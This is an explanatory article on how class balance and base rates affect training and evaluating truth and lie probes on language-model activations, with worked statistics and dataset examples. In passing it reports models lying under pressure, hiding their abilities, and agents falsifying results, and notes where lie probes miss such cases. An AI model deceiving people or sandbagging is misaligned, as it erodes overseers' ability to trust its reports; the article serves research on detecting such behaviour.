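# Class balance and base rates in training and testing truth probes

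## Truth probes, base rates and the measures of a detector

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true or false. The technique comes from image recognition. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes by training simple classifiers on the activations of two image networks. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* used such a classifier to estimate the probability that a sentence is truthful, based on a model's activations as it reads or generates the sentence.

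Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on a set of sentences, half of them true and half false, and most builders of truth probes have done the same. Statements in actual use are seldom so evenly split. A well-edited encyclopedia may contain two false statements in a hundred, while most of a model's answers to trick questions may be false. How well a score on the balanced set predicts a probe's performance in either setting depends on what the score measures.

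### From activation to verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per token at each layer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses activations from 85 prompts run through this model. They were recorded at the last token of each prompt, once before the first layer and once after every layer, for a total of about 7.6 million numbers.

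A linear probe usually works on one layer and one token. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the intercept:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is the intercept. Geometrically, the activation is a point in d-dimensional space, the weights define a direction in it, and the score measures how far along that direction the point lies.

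To train the probe, a builder collects activations for statements already known to be true or false and looks for weights that separate the true from the false. Logistic regression, the most common method, uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, and picks the weights and intercept that make the known labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a simpler method that uses the difference between the average activations of the true and false statements as the direction.

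The builder also has to choose which activations the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark used those at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, because swapping activations there changed whether the model labeled the statement TRUE or FALSE. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and classified unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy. Some truth probes are nonlinear. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes Azaria and Mitchell's as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The measures below apply to any probe that gives each statement a score.

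A probe flags every statement that scores above a set threshold. In logistic regression, the default threshold is a sigmoid output of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0, so the intercept determines where the default threshold falls along the probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark subtract the dataset's average activation from every activation and train without an intercept, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) does the same. Their default threshold therefore falls at the average of the training data.

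Researchers can change a probe's default threshold, which alters its verdicts but not its scores. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, set each probe's threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a collection of ordinary chat responses.

### What counts as a positive

A "positive" is an instance of whatever a detector is meant to detect. Here the probe detects falsehoods, so a positive is a false statement, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use this coding in *Telling FIBS*, where they train their probes to output 1 for a falsehood and 0 otherwise. Cooney and colleagues also count a lie as a positive.

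Many papers instead treat true as the positive class. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier outputs the probability that a statement is truthful, and Marks and Tegmark's direction runs from false to true. To compare such results with those of a falsehood detector, a reader has to reverse the sign of the scores and relabel the results.

"False" also needs a definition before anyone can count false statements. Marks and Tegmark mean factually wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues mean a statement that the model believes to be false, which could still be correct. Some statements fit neither label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, invented place names and wrote sentences about them, such as one locating the city of Staakess in Marbate, reasoning that a model can have learned nothing about either. A two-way probe still has to call these true or false.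 The study's dataset of city locations holds 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 that are neither, so it is 50% false if the last group is excluded and 38% false if it is included.

### Three proportions

Three proportions of false statements matter for a truth probe, and discussions of "balance" often confuse them. The training mix is the proportion in the data the builder uses to fit the probe's weights. The test mix is the proportion in the data the builder uses to measure its performance. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the proportion in the stream of statements where someone uses the probe in practice. The builder chooses the training and test mixes, but the base rate depends on the stream and is often unknown.

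The training mix, the test mix and the base rate in deployment differ widely in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026). Tyagi and Heimersheim are concerned about a future in which models misbehave so seldom that developers have only a few confirmed cases, but they describe this base rate only as "rare" and give no number. They trained probes for spam on 1 to 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, a mix of at most 0.6% positive, and probes for dishonest answers on equally few positives and 340 negatives. They tested the probes on sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives so that the imbalance in training would not skew the results. Describing the whole study as "balanced" or "imbalanced" would therefore be wrong about at least one of these proportions.

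### The confusion table and what follows from it

Once a threshold is set, every statement falls into one of four cells. A false statement is a true positive if the probe flags it and a false negative if it does not. A true statement is a false positive if the probe flags it and a true negative if it does not. The names are awkward for truth probes because "true" means only that the probe's verdict was right, so a "true positive" is a false statement.

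A medical example with unequal errors shows the measures more clearly than a symmetrical one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Using data on 894 women, they flagged every tumour with an estimated probability of 10% or more. Here, a malignant tumour corresponds to a false statement and a benign tumour to a true one.

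| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant (false statement) | 414 true positives | 20 false negatives | 434 |
| Benign (true statement) | 164 false positives | 296 true negatives | 460 |
| Total | 578 | 316 | 894 |

All the usual measures at a fixed threshold are fractions of these cells.

| Measure | Meaning for a truth probe | In the tumour data |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall, sensitivity) | share of false statements that the probe flags | 414/434 = 95.4% |
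| False-positive rate | share of true statements that the probe flags | 164/460 = 35.7% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged statements that are false | 414/578 = 71.6% |
| Negative predictive value | share of unflagged statements that are true | 296/316 = 93.7% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 710/894 = 79.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate | (95.4% + 64.3%)/2 = 79.9% |

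The true-negative rate in the last line, also called specificity, is one minus the false-positive rate.

The true-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated from a single row of the confusion table. If the researchers had recruited twice as many women with benign tumours of the same kind, false positives and true negatives would both have doubled and the false-positive rate would have stayed at 35.7%. Precision and the negative predictive value are each calculated from a single column, which contains both kinds of tumour, so extra benign cases would have changed them. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the row measures condition on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the prediction is made, whereas the column measures condition on the verdict. Someone looking at a flagged statement knows the verdict and wants to know whether it is right, so they need precision.

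The row measures are only assumed to hold steady when the mix of true and false statements changes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* gives the condition for medical tests, which is that disease status must be the only thing that affects the result. For a probe, the true statements in use must get scores like those of the true statements in the test, and the same must hold for false statements.

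Accuracy depends on the mix in a simple way:

accuracy = (share false) × (true-positive rate) + (share true) × (true-negative rate)

When 2% of statements are false, a probe that never flags a statement as false has an accuracy of 98%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on true statements and accuracy on false ones, whatever their proportions in the data. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason. The two measures are equal when exactly half the statements in the test set are false.

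The table also shows how the measures change when a paper codes true as positive. That paper's true-positive rate is the true-negative rate here, and its precision is the negative predictive value here. In the tumour data, this swap would raise precision from 71.6% to 93.7% with no change in the model. Balanced accuracy stays the same, but the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, changes, which Van Calster and colleagues count among its faults.

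### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe's scores separate true from false statements without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen false statement scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so it is 0.5 for a probe that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a perfect ranking.

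McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write AUROC in a form that shows that it doesn't depend on class balance. If we set the threshold at each false statement's score in turn and record the false-positive rate (the share of true statements flagged as false), AUROC is 1 minus the average of those rates. The ratio of true to false statements does not appear in the formula.

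AUROC averages over every threshold, so it can be high even when the probe does badly at the threshold a user needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which the agent had falsified something, and at a 1% rate it caught 18.9%.

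A probe that reports probabilities is calibrated if about 30% of the statements to which it gives a 30% probability of being false are in fact false, and likewise for every other probability. A probe can rank statements well without being calibrated. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the tumour data, yet its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers where the doctors found 434. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make them useless as probabilities but leave the AUROC at 0.91. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that passing a truth probe's scores through a sigmoid puts them between 0 and 1 but does not make them calibrated probabilities.

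"Calibrate" is also used more loosely in this literature. Cooney and colleagues "calibrate" a threshold by setting it to flag 1% of ordinary chat. Marks and Tegmark call a prompting method calibrated because they chose its cut-off so that half the statements were classified as true, which makes sense only when half of them are true.

### A running example

The rest of the argument uses a hypothetical probe whose behaviour we can calculate exactly. Its scores are normally distributed with variance 1 within each class, with mean 0 for true statements and mean 2 for false ones. Medical statisticians use similar two-normal models to study diagnostic scores, for example in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for the Joint Assessment*.

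With the threshold at 1, halfway between the means, the probe misses a false statement only if the statement scores more than one standard deviation below the mean for false statements, so the true-positive rate is 84.1%. It flags a true statement only if the statement scores more than one standard deviation above the mean for true statements, so the false-positive rate is 15.9%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, is therefore 84.1%. The AUROC is the probability that a random false statement scores higher than a random true one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is 0.92.

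On a test set of 1,000 false and 1,000 true statements, this probe flags 841 of the false ones and 159 of the true ones. So 84.1% of its 1,000 flags are correct, and 84.1% of the 1,000 statements it leaves unflagged are true. Precision and the negative predictive value match the balanced accuracy only because half the set is false and the threshold is midway. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the true-positive rate to 50%, the false-positive rate to 2.3% and balanced accuracy to 73.9%, while the AUROC stays at 0.92.

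These are realistic figures. One activation probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 and a median AUROC of 0.91 on models they had prompted to lie. On models they had trained to lie, the medians fell to 0.52 and 0.75. In a two-normal model, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy probably came from a poorly placed threshold.

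The model overstates detection at very low false-positive rates. Two normal distributions of equal variance with the AUROC of the *AgentDecept* probe would give a true-positive rate of about 71% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the rate in the benchmark is 18.9%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms on single turns and detections on whole runs, but a gap that wide suggests that some honest behaviour scores much higher than a normal distribution would predict.

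Even if scores behave exactly as the model assumes, a published result of 84.1% balanced accuracy and 0.92 AUROC leaves open what that result means in practice when 2%, 10% or 90% of the statements being tested are false.

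## Why most training sets are half true and half false

Most sets of true and false statements are evenly split because their builders make one false statement from each true one. They turn an entry in a table of facts into a true sentence, then change one value to make a false sentence. The even split therefore doesn't depend on the proportions of true and false statements in the text that people or models write.

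### One true sentence, one false

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 dataset is the best-known example. They wanted clearly true or clearly false sentences on several unrelated topics, so they could train a classifier on some topics and test it on another. For cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, they used tables with a row for each item and a column for each property. The row for hydrogen gave them the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false one, they copied the value from another row picked at random, so hydrogen's atomic number became 34. If the two values matched, they drew another row.

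For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. They removed 48 facts because at least one of two human annotators questioned the label. The finished dataset has 6,084 sentences. The smallest topic is scientific facts, with 612 sentences, and the largest is cities, with 1,458.

Marks and Tegmark also wrote one true and one false sentence for each city in their set. Their 1,980 number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", are half true and half false because they include every pair of 45 number words in both orders, and exactly one of the two sentences for each pair is true.

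Adding a negated copy of every statement also gives an even split, because negation reverses the label. "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, but becomes true when "means" is changed to "does not mean". If 60% of the original statements are true, 40% of the negations are, so the combined set is still exactly 50% true. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) uses six single-topic sets together with a negated copy of each. A similar collection in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) has 3,167 affirmative statements and 3,167 negated ones.

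If two statements are each true half the time, independently of each other, the compound statement "both A and B" is true only a quarter of the time. Marks and Tegmark therefore made each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that both are true with probability 1/2. For "either A or B" they made each part true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, so that both are false with probability 1/2.

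Builders of lie detectors often pair prompts instead of sentences. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, so half the examples are honest and half deceptive. They trained a probe to tell which instruction preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

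### Balance imposed afterwards

Data from models or human labelling rarely has equal numbers of true and false statements, so researchers usually balance it. Marks and Tegmark did this with CommonClaim, a collection of GPT-3 statements that people had labelled true, false or neither. They kept the statements that all labellers agreed were true or false, then removed true ones until the two classes were the same size.

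Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, started with a much more lopsided collection. They asked nine language models for academic references and checked the 108,000 results against a bibliographic database and the web. The list of authors was wrong in 86% to 89% of references, depending on the citation style. Before training probes to detect these errors, they balanced the training and test data separately, dropping examples of the more common class until there were as many right as wrong, so that a probe couldn't get high accuracy just by predicting the majority class.

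Balancing a training set can mean discarding much of the data. When asked for fifteen references at a time, one probed model got 13.1% of author lists right. Out of 1,000 such lists, 131 would be right and 869 wrong, so a 1:1 sample could keep only 262.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) put language models under pressure to lie, then retrained models to recognise the lies. They trained and tested these detectors on data that was half lies and half truths, even though the share of responses that were lies ranged from 20% for one large model to 42% for another. The share also varied with the kind of lie: all the models lied more than 76% of the time in tests that gave them a reason to hide their abilities, but less than about 32% of the time in tests of whether they would agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

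A researcher can also select questions instead of answers. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* describes a set made by asking a model many trivia questions, ten times each, and keeping only those it answered correctly about half the time. One such question produced both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". The rationale was that a model with mixed answers knows something about the subject but is prone to error. The method discards every question that the model reliably gets right or wrong.

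| Set | Share true or honest | Source of the even split |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell, six topics | 50% in five topics, 53% in inventions | swapped values and opposites |
| Marks and Tegmark, 4,450 statements from CommonClaim | 50% | surplus true statements removed |
| *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, trivia answers | 48% to 52%, depending on the quiz source | questions selected |
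| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, cities, medicines and word meanings | 50% in each set, leaving out statements that are neither | correct and incorrect pairings, with negations |
| Natarajan and colleagues, training pairs | 50% | one honest and one deceptive prompt per statement |
| Hopkins and colleagues, lies under pressure | 50% | data balanced after collection |
| Chen and colleagues, fields of references | 50% | majority class cut down |

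The training data of Tyagi and Heimersheim, with at most ten positives, is a deliberate exception, although their test sets are even.

### The case for an even split

An even split makes accuracy easy to interpret, because guessing scores 50%. Azaria and Mitchell's best classifiers averaged 71% on one language model and 83% on another. The same kind of classifier averaged 54%, little better than guessing, when they trained it on the output of BERT, an older and smaller model. The 50% baseline applies only to sentences the classifier has not seen in training. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the classifier still reached 62.5% on its own training data.

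Balance also prevents a probe from getting high accuracy by giving the same answer every time. A constant answer scores at chance on balanced accuracy and AUROC, whatever the mix of true and false statements, so researchers who report those measures don't need a balanced test set to prevent this. Chen and colleagues, for example, report mostly AUROC.

A third advantage concerns training. Errors in either class's average activation affect the direction of a probe built, like Marks and Tegmark's, from the difference between the two averages. Suppose that activations along some direction have the same standard deviation, σ, in both classes. With n_F false and n_T true statements, drawn independently, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

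σ × √(1/n_F + 1/n_T)

If true and false statements have the same standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between their means is smallest, for a fixed total, when there are equal numbers of each. With 500 statements of each kind it is 0.063σ. With 20 false statements and 980 true ones it is 0.226σ, about as large as with a balanced set of only 78 statements.

This is a good reason to split a fixed labelling budget evenly, but not to discard data that is already labelled. If a builder has only 20 false statements and cuts the true ones to 20 to match, the standard error rises from 0.226σ to 0.316σ.

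Finally, even splits make it possible to compare accuracy across topics, models and kinds of lie. In the raw data of Hopkins and colleagues, a detector that always answered "lie" would be right more than 76% of the time on hidden abilities and less than about 32% of the time on agreement with users, only because the models lied more often in the first category. With half lies and half truths in each category, it would score 50% on both.

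### Balance within topics

A set can be even as a whole and very uneven within each topic. Consider 2,000 statements, half of them about obscure towns and half about capitals:

| Topic | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure towns | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Capitals | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Whole set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

A probe that detects only the topic, and flags every statement about a town, is right about 900 of the towns and 900 of the capitals, so its accuracy is 90%. Using balanced accuracy does not correct for this. It is also 90%, because the probe flags 900 of the 1,000 false statements and 100 of the 1,000 true ones. The AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Although this probe has learned nothing about truth, it is more accurate than the probe in the running example, which scores 84.1%.

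The problem shows up when the measures are calculated for each topic separately. Among the towns, the probe flags every statement, true or false, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. It is also 50% among the capitals. A builder can prevent this by writing one true and one false statement about each town and each capital.

Some datasets have no balance between true and false statements within topics. *TruthEval* (2024), a collection of statements for questioning language models, sorts them into categories such as facts, misconceptions and stereotypes. All the facts are true, and all the misconceptions and stereotypes are false. A probe trained on these three categories could get every label right by recognising the category.

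The citation data may have a milder form of the problem. For the model that Chen and colleagues probed, the share of correct titles ranged from almost none on some research topics to more than 90% on others. They balanced the training and test data as a whole, not within each topic. They also put each topic entirely in either the training or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising which topics had few correct titles. It could still have learned a general sign that a subject is obscure and used that on new topics.

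Each of Azaria and Mitchell's topics is close to half true and half false, but a topic can contain smaller groups of statements that are not. Suppose a dataset states which country each city is in, 100 of its 1,000 cities are in China, and the builder picks each false country with equal probability from a list of 50. About 18 false statements will then end in "China", compared with 100 true ones, and a probe could learn that "China" usually means true. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this in their city statements by picking false countries in proportion to how often they appeared in the true statements, which makes statements ending in "China" true about half the time. Azaria and Mitchell's method of copying a value from a random row has much the same effect.

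However, it fails when one value is very common. In a table of 80 solid elements and 20 gases, the true sentences end in "solid" 80 times and "gas" 20 times. Each false sentence has to use the other value, so the false ones end in "gas" 80 times and "solid" 20 times. The set is exactly half true, yet a probe that uses only the last word can score 80%. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* raises a related concern, that properties with few possible values may be easier to judge. Azaria and Mitchell's practice of testing on a topic left out of training helps, since a classifier trained without sentences about elements can't have learned this pattern from them.

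Compound sentences have a similar weakness. On Marks and Tegmark's "both A and B" sentences, a probe that classified B perfectly but did not use A would score 79%, because it would be right whenever B is false (29% of the time) and whenever both parts are true (50%).

### What an even split leaves out

An evenly split training set gives no information about the base rate in use. Taking 500 true and 500 false statements produces a set that is 50% false, whether they come from an encyclopedia in which 2% of statements are false or a stream of answers in which 90% are. Likewise, the set of trivia answers would be about half true whether the model got most questions right or most of them wrong.

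The assumption of an even split can also be built into a method, as it was in Marks and Tegmark's cut-off for prompting. Azaria and Mitchell report that their prompting baseline also gave equal numbers of "true" and "false" verdicts. A method that always flags half the statements as false would wrongly flag at least 480 true ones in a set of 1,000 where 20 are false.

Two-class sets also leave out statements that are neither true nor false, and many whose truth is disputed. Marks and Tegmark dropped the "neither" statements from CommonClaim, and they deleted Spanish words with more than one good translation. *TruthEval* reports that its "controversy" category was hard to label with a yes or no.

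Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested two-way probes on their statements about invented words and names. The probes could abstain, but they often labelled these statements true or false with confidence.

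## What the training mix changes in the probe

Suppose two probes' training sets contain the same kinds of statements, but half are false in one set and only a tenth in the other. With plenty of data and well-behaved activations, the probes end up with the same weights and differ only in the intercept, so they rank statements identically but have different default thresholds. With very few false statements, or more dimensions than statements, the mix can change the weights too.

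### The linear discriminant

Linear discriminant analysis is the clearest case. In its usual form, it assumes that the activations of false and true statements follow multivariate normal distributions with means μ_F and μ_T, respectively, and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers vary together.

Bayes' rule then gives the log odds that a statement with activation h is false:

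log odds(false | h) = log[p(h | false) / p(h | true)] + log(share false / share true)

Here p(h | false) is the density of false statements at h, and the shares are those of the training set. Apart from a constant, the log of a normal density is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). Subtracting the expression for true statements from the one for false statements cancels the quadratic term, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, because both classes have the same Σ. That leaves a linear score, wᵀh + b, with

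w = Σ⁻¹(μ_F − μ_T)

b = −½wᵀ(μ_F + μ_T) + log(share false / share true)

The training mix changes the probe's intercept but not its weights. The first part of the intercept puts the threshold halfway between the two class means, and the second part shifts it if the classes are uneven. *ImGCL* (2022), a paper on classifying the nodes of a network, shows that in one dimension the shift is the variance divided by the distance between the means, times the log of the class ratio. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) derives a class-size term of the same kind.

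In the running example the variance is 1 and the means are 2 apart, so the threshold moves by half the log of the ratio.

| Share false in training | Intercept | Default threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −5.89 | 2.95 | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | −4.20 | 2.10 | 46.1% | 1.8% |
| 50% | −2.00 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 90% | 0.20 | −0.10 | 98.2% | 53.9% |

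The AUROC is 0.92 in every row. The low true-positive rates at the top of the table are acceptable if users apply the probe to the same mix it was trained on. In a stream with 10% false statements, a threshold of 2.10 gives 93.0% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for a threshold of 1. The low rates become a defect when half the stream is false, because the probe misses more than half of the false statements.

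The result depends on the two classes having the same covariance. If false statements vary more than true ones, the usual estimate of Σ is an average of the two classes' covariance matrices, weighted by the number of statements in each class. Changing the mix then changes Σ, which changes the probe's weights.

### Sampling by label in logistic regression

Logistic regression leads to a similar result without normal distributions. It assumes only that the log odds are a linear function of the activation:

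log odds(false | h) = α + βᵀh

Suppose a builder draws the training set by label, keeping a fraction s_F of the false statements in a stream and a fraction s_T of the true ones. Epidemiologists call this case-control sampling. It multiplies the odds of being false by s_F/s_T at every activation, so in the sample

log odds(false | h) = α + log(s_F / s_T) + βᵀh

Keeping different fractions of the false and true statements changes the probe's intercept but not its weights. For example, if a stream of 50,000 statements contains 1,000 false ones, and a builder keeps all of those and 1,000 of the 49,000 true ones, the ratio of the fractions kept, s_F/s_T, is 49. The intercept therefore rises by log 49, or 3.89.

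This holds only if statements are selected by label alone. Keeping only the trivia questions that a model gets right about half the time violates this condition, because the statements left out probably have different activations from those kept.

The model must also be correctly specified, meaning that the log odds are linear in the activation. Otherwise no set of weights is right everywhere, and the fitted weights are a compromise that favours the regions where most of the training statements lie. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. The model has to make errors somewhere, and reweighting the examples changes where it makes them.

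When both conditions hold, the shift in the intercept is close to its predicted size. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated patients whose outcomes followed a logistic model, balanced the classes in the training data and measured how much the fitted models overestimated the log odds for new patients. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, the formula predicts an error of log 99, or 4.6, which is enough to turn a 1% risk into a 50% risk. The median error was at least 4.5. For 10%, the formula predicts 2.2, and the median was at least 2.1. For 30%, it predicts 0.85, and the median was at least 0.7. Refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the median error to within 0.07 of zero in nearly every setting.

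### Probes without an intercept

A difference-of-means probe with no intercept, like that of Marks and Tegmark, has no place for the log term. Its zero point is the average of whatever data the builder centred:

zero point = (share false) × μ_F + (share true) × μ_T

Centring moves the mean of the data to the origin, but this mean is the midpoint between the class means only when half the data are false. Marks and Tegmark prove that a difference-of-means probe corrected for covariance has the same direction as logistic regression. Their proof assumes class means at θ and −θ, with the origin halfway between them. Centring their true/false datasets roughly satisfies this assumption because the datasets contain nearly equal numbers of true and false statements.

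In the running example, data with 10% false statements have a mean score of 0.2, so centring moves the zero point from 1 to 0.2. Out of 1,000 statements, the probe flags 96 of the 100 false ones and 379 of the 900 true ones, which gives a false-positive rate of 42% and a precision of about 20%.

| Share false in the centred data | Zero point | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
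|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 97.5% | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 96.4% | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 57.9% | 3.6% | 99.3% |

As false statements become rarer, centring and the linear discriminant move the threshold in opposite directions. The discriminant's threshold rises, so the probe flags fewer true statements as false. With centring, the zero point falls towards the average score of true statements, until the probe flags almost half of them. *Linear classifier, least-squares cost function, and outliers* (2018) describes a similar effect in a least-squares classifier whose boundary passes through the centroid of the data. When the classes are unequal in size, the boundary moves towards the larger one and cuts through it.

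A probe trained on an even set can have the same problem if its user centres each new batch of statements on the batch's own average, because the batch's mix then sets the threshold. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's own mean when they plot activations. For probes, they say that they centre the data but not which average they subtract from a test set. The choice has little effect on errors caused by the mix in their near-even sets, but it would matter a great deal in a stream that is 2% false.

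A user can avoid this by computing the centre once, on the training data, and reusing it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, fit the scaling of their activations on training data only. If the training set is uneven, the builder can centre on the midpoint between the two class averages instead of the overall average. *Learning Confidence Bounds for Classification with Imbalanced Data* (2024) describes this as the rule a minimum-distance classifier uses. Centring on the midpoint keeps the threshold in the running example at 1 for every mix.

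Adding log(share false / share true) to a difference-of-means score is not a reliable alternative. The term is in log odds, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a difference-of-means probe outputs a distance from a boundary. If the activations were ten times as large, the score would be a hundred times as large, and the added term would hardly move the threshold.

Subtracting one centre from all the data doesn't affect AUROC, since every score moves by the same amount, but centring batches with different mixes separately and then pooling their scores does.

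### Few examples of the rarer class

The formulas so far treat the class averages as known. In practice, a builder has to estimate them, and the number of examples in the rarer class limits how accurate the estimates can be. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, argues that the number of rare cases matters, not their share. In Allison's examples, events make up 2% of each sample, but 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty.

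A probe's weights can remain useful even when the training mix is extreme. In *Infinitely imbalanced logistic regression*, Owen (2007) kept the number of rare cases fixed and let the number of common ones grow without limit. The intercept usually falls to minus infinity, as the log term does, but under mild conditions the weights approach a finite and useful limit that depends on the rare cases only through their average. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) extends the result to a broad class of linear classifiers and interprets the limit as a reweighting. For a truth probe trained with very few false statements, the limiting weights β make the average of the true activations, with each activation h counted in proportion to e^(βᵀh), equal to the average false activation.

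In the running example, the scores of true statements are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and reweighting them in this way moves their mean from 0 to β. β therefore equals the average false score, which is 2, and the linear discriminant has this same weight at any mix. But any error in the average false score causes an equal error in the weight. With 10 false statements, that average has a standard error of 0.32.

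A finite sample of true statements also adds noise to the probe's weights. In *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Goldman and Zhang (2022) found that when the common class is normally distributed, the variance of the weights depends exponentially on the distance, in standard deviations, between the rare class's average and the common class. This is probably because the reweighted average relies on the few common cases that resemble the rare ones.

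An activation has thousands of dimensions, and errors accumulate over them. Suppose that a difference-of-means probe reads 100 independent directions, each with variance 1 in both classes, and that the class means differ by 2 in one direction and not at all in the others. With perfect knowledge of the means, the AUROC is 0.92. With estimated means, the squared length of the error in the probe's direction is on average

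100 × (1/n_F + 1/n_T)

where n_F and n_T are the numbers of false and true statements. With 10 of each it is 20, five times the squared length of the real difference, and the AUROC is roughly 0.72. Increasing the true statements to 1,750 halves the squared error and raises the AUROC to about 0.77. With 100 false statements, the same change from a balanced set to 1,750 true ones raises it only from about 0.88 to 0.90. Extra true statements can remove at most half of the squared error in a balanced set. Only more false statements can remove the rest.

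### Regularisation and separable classes

Builders limit this noise with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. The commonest form, L2, penalises the sum of the squared weights. In detecting hallucinations from about 4,000 numbers per activation, Lee and colleagues compared several linear methods, averaging over three models and three datasets:

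| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant with a regularised covariance matrix | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |

A penalty also changes what the mix does. When it is very strong and leaves the intercept free, the weights from logistic regression are approximately proportional to

n × (share false) × (share true) × (μ_F − μ_T)

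where n is the number of statements. The direction is then the difference of means at any mix, and only the length of the weights changes. With a very weak penalty and plenty of correctly specified data, the direction is also the same at any mix, but it is the one that corrects for covariance. At intermediate strengths the mix affects the direction, because it affects how much the data count against the penalty. The product of the two shares is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when 10% of statements are false. A penalty that covers the intercept as well pulls it towards zero, so the log term appears only in part.

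High-dimensional data cause another problem for probes trained without a penalty. A linear probe that reads d numbers can perfectly separate any d + 1 statements, however they are labeled, unless their activations line up in some special way. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers per activation, so a probe can separate 2,561 statements, more than many truth datasets contain.

Once a probe separates the classes, doubling all its weights makes every correct label more probable, so training has no finite optimum and the weights keep growing. A theorem of Soudry and colleagues, on which Byrd and Lipton base their study, shows that the direction of the weights converges to the one that gives the boundary with the widest margin, which lies as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side. Class weights, which make errors on one class count more, don't change where the statements lie, so they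 don't change this boundary.

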